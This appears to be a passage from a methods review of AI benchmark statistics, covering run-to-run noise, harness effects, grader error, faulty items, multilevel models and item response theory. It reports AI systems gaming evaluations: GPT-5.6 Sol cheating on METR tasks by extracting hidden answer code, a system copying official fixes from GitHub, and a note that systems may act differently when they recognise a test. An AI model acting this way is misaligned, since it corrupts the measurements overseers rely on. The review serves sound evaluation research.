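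Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the study as it stood in March, with 14 systems, over 500 benchmark runs and twelve metrics. The later conference version has 15 systems. Most agents handled tool failures and altered formats well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied substantially, and the newest systems were only modestly better. The study measures sensitivity to rewording by dividing accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording, and caps the ratio at 1. Chance differences can therefore lower the ratio but not raise it above 1, so even a system unaffected by wording would average slightly below 1.

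The twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. Outcome consistency on one task is calculated as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.16. With five runs, an agent whose true success rate is 50% will average 0.2 instead of 0, so low values need a correction.

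Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability. According to Princeton University's comment, reliability matters to users because two agents can have the same average score when one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks in each run. Users can anticipate and work around only the first agent's failures. The evidence comes from 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with one harness for each set, so another harness might give different reliability profiles.

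### Sampling settings and reasoning budget

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of system, harness and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that ask an agent to fix reported problems in real software. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero, a difference well within run-to-run noise. An evaluator therefore can't apply one system's temperature correction to another, and should test each system at the temperature people will use.

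Runs at a temperature of zero still differed, as they did in the experiment by Blackwell and colleagues. Across the twelve combinations, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Bjarnason and colleagues traced this variation to small differences in the first few percent of the text, which led the agent to a different solution. They conclude that a published improvement of 2 to 3 points may be noise if it is based on single runs.

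The range of scores across ten runs is larger than the error in a typical comparison between two runs. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the highest and lowest of ten scores will differ by about 4.6 points on average, while two single runs will differ by about 1.7.

Many systems also have a setting for how much they reason before answering. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 problems from Meta, tested 11 AI models at several reasoning levels each. In several model families, the gap between the lowest and highest level was 0.6 to 0.9 logits (units of log-odds). A gain of 0.9 logits raises a 50% score on an item of standard steepness to about 71%. The gaps between levels are at least as large as those between neighbouring families, so a ranking that tests each model at one setting partly reflects the choice of settings. Since users choose how much reasoning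 to pay for, evaluators should report the score and cost at each level.

### The harness

Comparisons of harnesses need repeated runs of the same harness as a control, because scores also change between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven systems in three harnesses for coding agents (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed the same share. No harness led consistently. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of twelve differences between harnesses were no larger than 5 points, judging by their 90% intervals.

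Some pairings were exceptions. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two, apparently because OpenCode did not continue responses that hit the output limit. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how OpenCode affects the other.

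Earlier comparisons cited by Liu and Han found spreads of 23.8 and 27.4 points between harnesses. In the second comparison, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so some of the spread came from how well the researchers had connected each harness. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found differences of 0 to 8 points within each of two systems on 50 tasks, though tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), gaps between harnesses on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard are much larger than most of the reported standard errors.

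These results suggest that competent harnesses usually give similar coding scores, but that a poor match between system and harness can lower scores by 10 points or more. An evaluator can find a poor match by trying at least two harnesses and rerunning one of them. Small studies often miss moderate effects. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han could detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

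Simple question-and-answer tests seem to leave less room for such effects. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with scores that eight developers had published or endorsed. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and the developers' scores were 0.7 points higher on average. None of the gaps was statistically significant. The significance test may have missed real gaps, because its standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points appear to include variation between questions even though both sides used the same ones. Still, the small average gap is evidence against widespread inflation of developers' scores on this benchmark.

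### One system, two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and scores it by comparing the number of actions it takes with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's flagship system in September 2026. In the Standard harness, the system carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the system's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction).

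| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. When effort is the same, the gap ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to 80 points at the low setting. The gap appears at all six levels, so chance variation in a single run cannot plausibly explain it. The higher scores also cost less, at $17,332 against $26,098 for maximum effort.

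ARC Prize publishes two headline scores separately, each labelled with its harness. The Standard harness runs systems from different developers through the same minimal interface, so its score is useful to a researcher comparing developers on equal terms. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a system performs with the memory features its developer built for it, so its score is useful to a company that will use those features. The average of the two scores, about 81%, would not describe performance under any harness that anyone could run, and it would change if ARC Prize added a third harness.

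Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate progress. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a similar harness effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the system's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness discarded the system's private reasoning after every action, and eventually its oldest moves. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

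### Memory limits and crashed runs

Agents install software and run programs during a test, so the computers they run on affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six levels of computing resources. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts when each task's recommended allowance was a strict limit, and 0.5% when there was no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without the limit (p < 0.01).

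The gain had two causes. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and the success rate did not change significantly. Beyond that, they made new strategies possible. In one task, some systems started by installing a large set of statistical packages, and under the strict limit they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed little memory, so a tight limit tests how sparingly a system uses resources as well as how well it programs.

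Anthropic recommends a guaranteed resource allowance and a higher hard limit, set close enough together that scores at the two levels agree within noise. Evaluators can then keep resources within that range and publish both levels. Terminal-Bench 4.0 was calibrated this way and has fewer timeouts and errors. The effect of extra resources depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on coding-agent leaderboards until these settings match.

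Evaluators also have to decide how to score a run that crashes or returns nothing. Counting it as a failure can penalise a system for a server fault. In Patel and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4's highest reasoning level had a lower plain average than the next level down because of failed responses, and treating those responses as missing reversed the order. But when a system reasons for too long to finish its answer, that is a real failure for the user. Liu and Han sensibly counted runs that hit a time or output limit and excluded those lost to infrastructure faults.

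### Automated graders

Essays, plans and other open-ended answers often need a grader, and evaluators increasingly use another AI system to grade them because human grading is slow and expensive. Suppose a grader passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A system with a true success rate of 20% would score 0.95 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 27%, and one with a true rate of 90% would score 86.5%. The grader's errors would shrink the gap between the two systems by 15%, from 70 percentage points to 59.5.

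Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion:

true rate = (observed rate − 10%) / (95% − 10%)

But the error rates are estimates too. If the 10% comes from human checks of 100 wrong answers, its standard error is 3 points. That alone adds an error of about 2.8 points to the weaker system's corrected score, no matter how many answers the automated grader marks.

The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a method that estimates the grader's errors and the system's performance together. It uses a generalised linear model, which predicts each grade from a weighted sum of factors. For a pass-or-fail test, a simple version is

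log-odds of a pass = system's performance + grader's leniency + bonus for the grader's own family + effect of answer length

The last two terms cover known biases of automated graders, which tend to favour answers from related systems and answers that are longer. If humans and automated graders mark some of the same answers, the model can estimate how far the automated grades depart from the human ones. The method is Bayesian and gives a range of plausible values for every term, so uncertainty about the grader widens the interval for the system's performance. *Skewed Score* (2025), which presents the method, demonstrates it on simulated data, so the results don't show how large grader errors are in practice.

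Patel and colleagues marked all their results with five automated graders, whose average leniency differed by up to 8.2 points. The rankings of systems hardly changed between graders, with an average correlation of 0.996. A single grader may therefore be enough to rank systems, but a claim that a system exceeds a fixed threshold needs more care. Their measurement model requires the five leniency terms to add up to zero, so it can't detect leniency that all five graders share. Detecting that would take a comparison with human marks.

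### Faulty items

Some items reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, so the evaluator has to repair or remove them and rescore. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks of a popular coding benchmark, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the suspect ones. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the total. In one task, the instructions led two agents to report a name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample" because the original programmer had removed the suffix.

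The 66% figure overstates how many grades were wrong. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, and another 15 repairs fixed no defect. An audit by OpenAI, which Dan and colleagues cite, put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. In 403 of the 480 tasks, the main defect was of a kind that can make a correct solution fail, while in only 56 it made the task too easy or let an incomplete solution pass.

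Faulty items matter more as systems improve, because they account for a larger share of the remaining failures. If 5% of items reject every correct answer, no system can score above 95%. Those faulty items account for about 15% of the failures of a system that solves 70% of the sound items, and 84% of the failures of a system that solves 99% of them.

Errors in a benchmark can also distort measurements of calibration, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark used in the Princeton study. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, accuracy rose and the agents' confidence matched their results more closely.

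### Copied and memorised answers

A system can look up a published answer during a test or learn it beforehand in training. An evaluator can measure the effect of looking up answers by rerunning the test without internet access. While revising SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier system had copied the official solution from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The difference of 114 tasks is almost 16 percentage points on the full set of 731.

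Chance probably explains a few of those losses, since some outcomes change on any rerun. When a separate revision of the same benchmark blocked access to published solutions, 186 of one system's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes, which gives a sense of how many losses chance might explain. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with open web access, in which 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen systems fetched the official fix.

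Blocking the internet does not stop a system from using answers it learned in training. To detect those answers, an evaluator needs similar items that have never been public. Patel and colleagues released 615 of their problems and kept 205 private. All 820 were private when they tested the systems in their paper, so those results provide a clean baseline. If later systems gain more on the public items than on the private ones, training on the released problems is a likely cause. The check is fairly coarse, because with pass-or-fail scoring and a score near 80%, the gap for one system would have to exceed about 6 points to be statistically significant.

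### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier systems, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a system is predicted to succeed half the time. The estimate depends on how METR scores runs in which the system cheats, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public system it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

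| Scoring of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Success within the rules, given how often the system cheats |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Success in the runs where METR detected no cheating |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given | Passing the automatic scoring by any means |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The first interval, from METR's standard method, does not include either of the other two estimates, because it describes chance error under one scoring rule. A figure halfway between the estimates would not correspond to any scoring rule. Someone who wants to delegate work to the system would start with the first row, while the third is closer to a measure of how well the system can defeat a test.

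None of the three rows shows what the system could have done if cheating had been impossible. Scoring a cheating run as a failure assumes that an honest attempt would have failed. In the SWE-Bench Pro case, that would have been wrong for about two thirds of the copied solutions (237 of 351), though the proportion may be different for METR's longer tasks. Discarding the runs assumes that the remaining ones are representative, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Undetected cheating would count as success under all three rules.

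METR considers none of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the system was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a system cheats, so different instructions might change all three estimates. A more informative experiment would be to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.

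### When the goal is the best possible performance

Some evaluators object to averaging over prompts and harnesses. They argue that a capability test should measure the best a system can do, especially when the capability is dangerous. An attacker will look for a prompt that works and ignore those that don't. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that measuring average performance requires large samples, but best-case performance shows the limits of capability.

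The objection is correct when the goal is to estimate the best achievable score. Poor prompts are then failed attempts at elicitation, the effort to get a system's best performance, and including them in the average makes the estimate too low. For a company whose customers will write their own requests, the average over wordings is still the right quantity. The evaluator has to choose between the two quantities before looking at the results.

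Reporting the best score from several prompts biases the result upward. If an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts, and each score has an independent chance error of 1.5 points, the highest score will overstate the true score by about 2.3 points on average. Choosing the prompt on one set of items and measuring its score on another avoids this bias.

An evaluator's best score may also fall well short of what the system can achieve. OpenAI added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings. As a measure of what a system can do, a score is better read as a lower bound, alongside a description of the prompts, tools and budget used to produce it. A system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

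Retries are a simple form of elicitation, and evaluators can report their effect directly. In one harness, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. The 52.9% figure is relevant to an attacker who can recognise success and keep trying, and the 15.5% figure to an operator who needs the system to work every time. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success over many attempts, or success per dollar, alongside any best-case demonstration.

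## Multilevel models for nested test results

A single extra variance, such as the one for prompts, is easy to add to a standard error, but most evaluations have several sources of variation. Each system is run several times on each item, and each item belongs to a domain, such as chemistry or coding, whose items tend to resemble one another. Statisticians call these data nested, because every run belongs to one item and every item to one domain. Systems are crossed with items, because several systems attempt the same items. *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual benchmarks, crosses languages, systems and benchmarks, so each language appears with every system and every benchmark.

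A multilevel model has a separate term for each source of variation in scores and estimates all the terms together. The results include a success rate for each system in each domain and an estimate of how much each source contributes.

### Building the model one term at a time

For pass-or-fail results, the terms add up on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a success rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and about 1.4 at 80%. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so adding terms can never produce a success rate below 0 or above 100%. The full model is

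log-odds of success = overall level + system + domain + item + system-by-domain interaction

With invented values, the prediction for one system on one item builds up like this:

| Term added | Value | Total log-odds | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| A fairly strong system | +0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| A hard domain | −1.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| A very hard item | −2.0 | −1.5 | 18% |
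| The system's special strength in this domain | +0.7 | −0.8 | 31% |

A model with only an overall level gives the plain average. It assumes that every run has the same chance of success, and any set of results is enough to estimate it.

The system term assumes that a stronger system has the same advantage, in log-odds, on every item. Estimating it requires systems that attempted the same items, or at least a chain of shared items that connects them. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fitted such models to 29,923 runs on nine agent benchmarks, with many combinations missing. They warn that a prior can produce an estimate even when no data connect two systems, but it can't replace the missing evidence.

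The domain term treats the domains as draws from a normal distribution, and the model estimates the spread of that distribution. This assumes that the evaluator has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect any particular domain to be unusual. Estimating the spread also requires a fair number of domains, because two or three provide very little information about it.

Item difficulties usually have a normal distribution too. The evaluator needs several runs or several systems per item, because a single failure by one system could mean a hard item or bad luck. Difficulty can vary widely. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which measured factual errors in five language models, found a standard deviation of 2.8 logits between items. With that spread, an improvement of 1 logit raises the success rate on a middling item from 50% to 73%, but it raises the average over all items only from 50%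 to about 62%, because many items are too easy or too hard to change much. Readers need to know whether a reported effect describes a middling item or the average over all items.

Leaving out the item term also wastes information when several systems answer the same items. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small systems on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. With a term for subjects but none for items, the standard error of a difference between two systems was 1.57 points. Adding the item term reduced it to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 from an ordinary paired test.

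The interaction term allows a system to be unusually good or bad in one domain. Without it, the model forces every system to have the same profile of strengths and weaknesses. Each system must attempt several items in most domains, because otherwise a special strength can't be distinguished from a few lucky results. An evaluator could also add a term for each system on each item, but that requires repeated runs. Hardy and colleagues had too few repeats to separate this variation from chance.

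### Partial pooling

A domain with only five items gives a very uncertain success rate. The evaluator could report that rate anyway, or ignore the domain and use the overall rate. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each domain's estimate towards the overall rate, most strongly for domains with the least data.

A Beta(5,5) prior shows the arithmetic. It has the same effect as adding ten imaginary items to each domain, five solved and five failed. A system that solves 4 of 5 items in one domain and 32 of 40 in another has a raw rate of 80% in both, but the estimates differ:

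(4 + 5) / (5 + 10) = 60%

(32 + 5) / (40 + 10) = 74%

The small domain's own results have a weight of one third, and its 95% interval runs from about 35% to 82%. The large domain's own results have a weight of four fifths, and its 95% interval runs from about 61% to 85%.

In this example the evaluator chose the centre of 50% and the strength of the pull, but a multilevel model estimates both from the data. The more similar the domains' success rates are, the more strongly the model pulls each estimate toward the centre. If true success rates follow a Beta(5,5) distribution, pooling cuts the typical error for a five-item domain from 21 percentage points to 12.

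Pooling misleads when one domain differs greatly from the others. Suppose the system's true success rate in the five-item domain is 95%. Even a perfect score of 5 out of 5 gives an estimate of 67% and an interval from 42% to 87%, so no result could give an interval that includes 95%. With 38 successes on 40 items, the estimate would still be only 86%. This is a serious problem in tests for dangerous abilities, where the evaluator may be looking for just such an exceptional domain.

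An evaluator who suspects in advance that a domain differs from the others can give it a separate term that the model doesn't pool. The evaluator can also replace the normal distribution with one that has heavier tails, which pulls extreme domains less strongly toward the mean. Adding items to the domain helps under any model. Publishing the raw counts beside the pooled estimates is easy and lets readers see how far pooling has moved each estimate.

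### The HiBayES framework

AISI has built software for fitting these models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it in three analyses and compares each with conventional methods or simpler models.

The first analysis estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate at 47% on 1,257 coding items (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items (83% to 85%). A plain average over all items would be about 78%, because reasoning items outnumber coding items by more than five to one. The multilevel model puts overall performance midway between the domains. This is a different estimand, which an evaluator could also have estimated by averaging the two domain scores to get 65.5%.

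Luettgau and colleagues argue that the conventional error bars in this analysis are misleadingly narrow. But their charts compare bars of one standard error with 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide. Conventional 95% intervals calculated from the same scores and sample sizes run from 44% to 50% for coding and from 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost identical to the intervals from the multilevel model.

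The second analysis compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Conventional t-tests find GPT-4o ahead on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no reading questions. *HiBayES*, UK AISI's summary of the work, reports that the multilevel model suggests similar differences. Neither method has a term for individual items here, so neither uses the fact that both systems answered the same questions.

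The third analysis is a better argument for the approach. It covers four systems on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks at three levels of difficulty. Two of the systems ran at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the systems either succeeded every time or failed every time. A plain binomial model makes such a split very unlikely because it assumes one success rate for all the runs under given conditions. If the rate were 60%, ten successes in ten runs would happen 0.6% of the time. A beta-binomial model instead allows the success rate to vary from task to task.

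To choose between candidate models, Luettgau and colleagues use the Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a model would predict new data by taking its fit to the existing data and subtracting a penalty for flexibility. The beta-binomial model with reasoning effort scored better than binomial models with and without it. The binomial model without reasoning effort also uses a different distribution, so comparing it with the beta-binomial model doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The estimated effects are more direct evidence, and they show that more reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hard tasks.

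HiBayES is also supposed to suit evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but none of the three analyses tests this. Luettgau and colleagues call the GAIA analysis's ten runs per task a low-data setting, but the analysis has 11,650 results in total. Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues provide better support, because a Bayesian model with a term for groups of items produced intervals with close to the right coverage even in small samples.

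With little data, the estimates depend heavily on the prior. In the first HiBayES analysis, the prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 logits, or about 2.5 percentage points for success rates near 50%. Data from thousands of items outweighed this prior, and the two domains ended up about 1.8 logits apart. With only 10 items in a domain and a spread of 0.1, the domain's own results would get only about 2% of the weight in its estimate. The estimates would be very stable, but mostly because of the prior.

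Luettgau and colleagues' rule for judging two systems equivalent also needs care when data are scarce. Under this rule, two systems are equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one system's interval runs from 60% to 62% and the other's, based on a handful of runs, runs from 30% to 90%. The systems would count as equivalent even though the second could be 30 points worse. A safer method is to calculate an interval for the difference between the systems and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within a margin chosen beforehand.

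### NIST's study of 22 systems

NIST found that a multilevel model could give narrower intervals than conventional methods, whereas HiBayES seems to imply that conventional intervals are too narrow. The NIST study covers 22 systems on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multiple-choice test in many languages). For generalized accuracy on GPQA Diamond, averaging several runs per item gave narrower intervals than the simple average, and the multilevel model narrowed them further. Keller and colleagues also tested the approach on simulated data.

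The model's estimates of item difficulty show that chemistry questions on GPQA Diamond were harder for the 22 systems than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the systems. Questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level had about the same median difficulty. NIST suggests that people and AI systems may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Evaluators can also use the estimates to find suspect items, because a question that strong systems fail and weak ones pass may have an incorrect answer key.

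The study also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated runs on the same question. Some of the systems averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. Success on the penguin task varied more between questions and less between runs than success on the fallacies task.

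Whether results vary mostly between items or within them affects how an evaluator should spend a testing budget. Suppose two tasks each have 250 items and a score of 83%. The first has a between-item variance of 0.10 and a within-item variance of 0.04, and the second has these values reversed. With one run per item, the standard error for generalized accuracy is 2.4 points for both tasks. Ten runs per item reduce it to 2.0 points for the first and 1.4 for the second. Users might also gain more from asking the same question several times on the second task, since more of its variation comes from chance differences between runs of the same question.

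### Variation that more items cannot reduce

Hardy and colleagues extend the same kind of decomposition to harnesses. They measure reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For ranking underlying networks (each at a given reasoning setting) on one benchmark, the formula is

reliability = N / (N + I/n + H/h + E/(nh))

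Here N is the variance between networks, and n and h are the numbers of items and harnesses. I is the variance from different networks doing better on different items, H is the variance from different networks doing better with different harnesses, and E is the remaining variance. As n grows, the terms with I and E shrink towards zero, but H/h stays the same. If N is 1, H is 0.5 and there are two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, however many items the benchmark has.

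On the nine real benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete systems, each a network in a particular harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the underlying networks. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the figures for networks by at most about 0.10. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would do more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. One estimate of how well different harnesses preserve the ranking was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

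Hardy and colleagues also checked their model against four benchmarks left out of the fit. The model's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with scores on those benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for simple averages. Each comparison had only 6 to 20 networks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the model's estimates did better on all four.

### When the assumptions fail

The narrower interval from a multilevel model is justified only if the added assumptions hold, because they take the place of extra data. Suppose that two systems each make 10 runs at each of 200 items, and that each system has its own strengths and weaknesses from item to item, with a standard deviation of 1 logit. If an evaluator fits a model without a system-by-item term, and the variance p(1 − p) averages 0.2, the model gives the difference between the systems a standard error of about 0.07 logits.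 The typical error for new items of the same kind is about 0.12, so the 95% interval contains the true difference only about 74% of the time. With 100 runs per item, the interval shrinks by more than two thirds and contains the true difference only about a third of the time.

Published simulations from other fields show similar failures. *The impact of neglected confounding and interactions in mixed-effects meta-regression* (2023) used 10,000 simulated datasets in which two features and their interaction affected the outcome. Intervals from the full model had about 95% coverage. Leaving out the interaction reduced coverage to 89.8% and 90.6% for two estimates. Also leaving out one feature reduced coverage for the other feature's effect to 77.2%, even though this simplest model had the longest intervals for that effect.

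Jeanselme, Palma and Barrett (2025), in *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models*, simulated repeated medical measurements that fluctuated more for some patients than for others. A standard multilevel model assumes equal fluctuation, and its intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Adding irrelevant variables to a more flexible model did little harm, though it made fitting more than 50% slower. With plenty of data, then, leaving out a term that matters is usually worse than including an irrelevant one. The simulated outcomes were continuous, so the result applies most directly to partial-credit scores or token counts.

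Software can also drop a term without making it obvious. When Mandujano Reyes fitted a multilevel model to simulated pass-or-fail data with weak grouping, the software estimated zero variance for both groups and items, which made the data look independent. In a further simulation, standard errors that allowed for grouping were on average 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as the ordinary ones. If the standard error is too small by a factor of 2.1, a 95% interval covers the true value only about 65% of the time.

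Averaging the data before fitting a multilevel model can also bias its results. In simulations of psychology experiments, *Data aggregation can lead to biased inferences in Bayesian linear mixed models* (2022) found that averaging made tests too lenient for effects that vary a lot between people and too strict for effects that vary little. Averaging runs within items is fine for a simple standard error, but a multilevel model should be fitted to the individual results.

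### Checking a fitted model

Bayesian software estimates a model by drawing thousands of plausible sets of values in several separate sequences, called chains. If the chains settle in different places, the calculation has failed. The statistic R-hat compares variation between chains with variation within them, and should be very close to 1. The software also counts divergences, points where the sampling method broke down. There should be few or none. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, is a good example of reporting these checks. It lists every prior and reports four chains of 4,000 draws each, no divergences and no R-hat above 1.01.

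Sometimes the preferred model can't be estimated. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of coding agents, therefore used a linear model in place of the usual logistic one. The linear model's error assumptions failed, so the study treats the p-values only as nominal checks.

A badly wrong model can still converge, because convergence shows only that the calculation worked. To test the model itself, the evaluator uses it to simulate new results and compares them with the real ones. Almost any model reproduces the average, so it is more informative to compare the number of items that a system always or never solves, the spread of scores between domains and the number of items on which two systems disagree. If a system always solves 60 items in the real data but only 15 to 30 in the simulated datasets, the model is missing something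 important about the items.

An evaluator can easily test how sensitive the results are to the prior by refitting the model with different priors. In the pooling example, replacing Beta(5,5) with the flat prior Beta(1,1) raises the estimate for 4 successes in 5 from 60% to 71%, and the estimate for 32 in 40 from 74% to 79%. If a conclusion about the small domain depends on the choice of prior, the evaluator should report both results or collect more data. The evaluator can also detect a prior that implies absurd scores by simulating results from the priors alone before fitting the model.

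Finally, the evaluator can choose true values, simulate data from them, fit the model and count how often its intervals contain those values. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), which estimates the quality of a language model's answers from incomplete user ratings, did this 50 times. The intervals contained the true value every time, which is strong evidence against coverage much below 94%. But when the simulation and the fit share the same assumptions, the test can't reveal whether those assumptions are wrong for real data. For a harder test, the evaluator can deliberately violate an assumption in the simulation, for example by placing one domain far from the rest, and measure how much coverage drops.

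A simpler analysis of the same data is also a useful check, and Mandujano Reyes recommends publishing both analyses. In the six-system comparison, paired tests with a correction for multiple comparisons found 3 significant differences among the 15 pairs, and the multilevel model found 2 of those. The third had a p-value of 0.0034 under the multilevel model, just above the threshold of 0.0033. Whether that difference is significant depends on which of the two defensible methods the evaluator chooses, so a careful report would call it borderline.

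## Deciding whether one capability number is enough

A multilevel model can estimate a separate success rate for every system in every domain, but most rankings and trend lines describe each system with one number. That number may be an average score, which is either the share of items the system solves or its mean score across several benchmarks. It may also be a latent ability, an unobserved quantity that a measurement model infers from the pattern of successes and failures. The alternative is a profile with a number for each skill.

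A profile of separate skill scores can reveal a weakness that an average hides. But each score is based on fewer test items, and someone has to decide which skills exist and which items test them. Whether the extra scores are worth having depends on how closely the skills rise and fall together across systems, and on what the reader will use the result for.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

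Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams for people, places test-takers and items on the same scale. In the version with a single ability, the chance that a system solves item i is

probability of success = σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Here θ is the system's ability and bᵢ is the item's difficulty, and when they are equal the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination aᵢ sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. For a system one unit above an item's difficulty, the chance is 88% if a = 2 and 62% if a = 0.5.

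Two systems with the same average accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they attempted items of different difficulty. With a = 1 for every item, a score of 70% on items of difficulty 1 implies an ability of about 1.85, while the same score on items of difficulty −1 implies about −0.15.

Two systems with the same score can also get different ability estimates when they attempted the same items, because the estimate weights each solved item by its discrimination. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items of difficulty 0, 50 with high discrimination (a = 2) and 50 with low discrimination (a = 0.5). System A solves 40 of the high-discrimination items and 10 of the others, and system B solves 10 of the high-discrimination items and 40 of the others. Both score 50%, but the best-fitting abilities are about 0.45 for A and −0.45 for B. On a new item with a = 1 and difficulty 0, these predict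 success rates of 61% for A and 39% for B.

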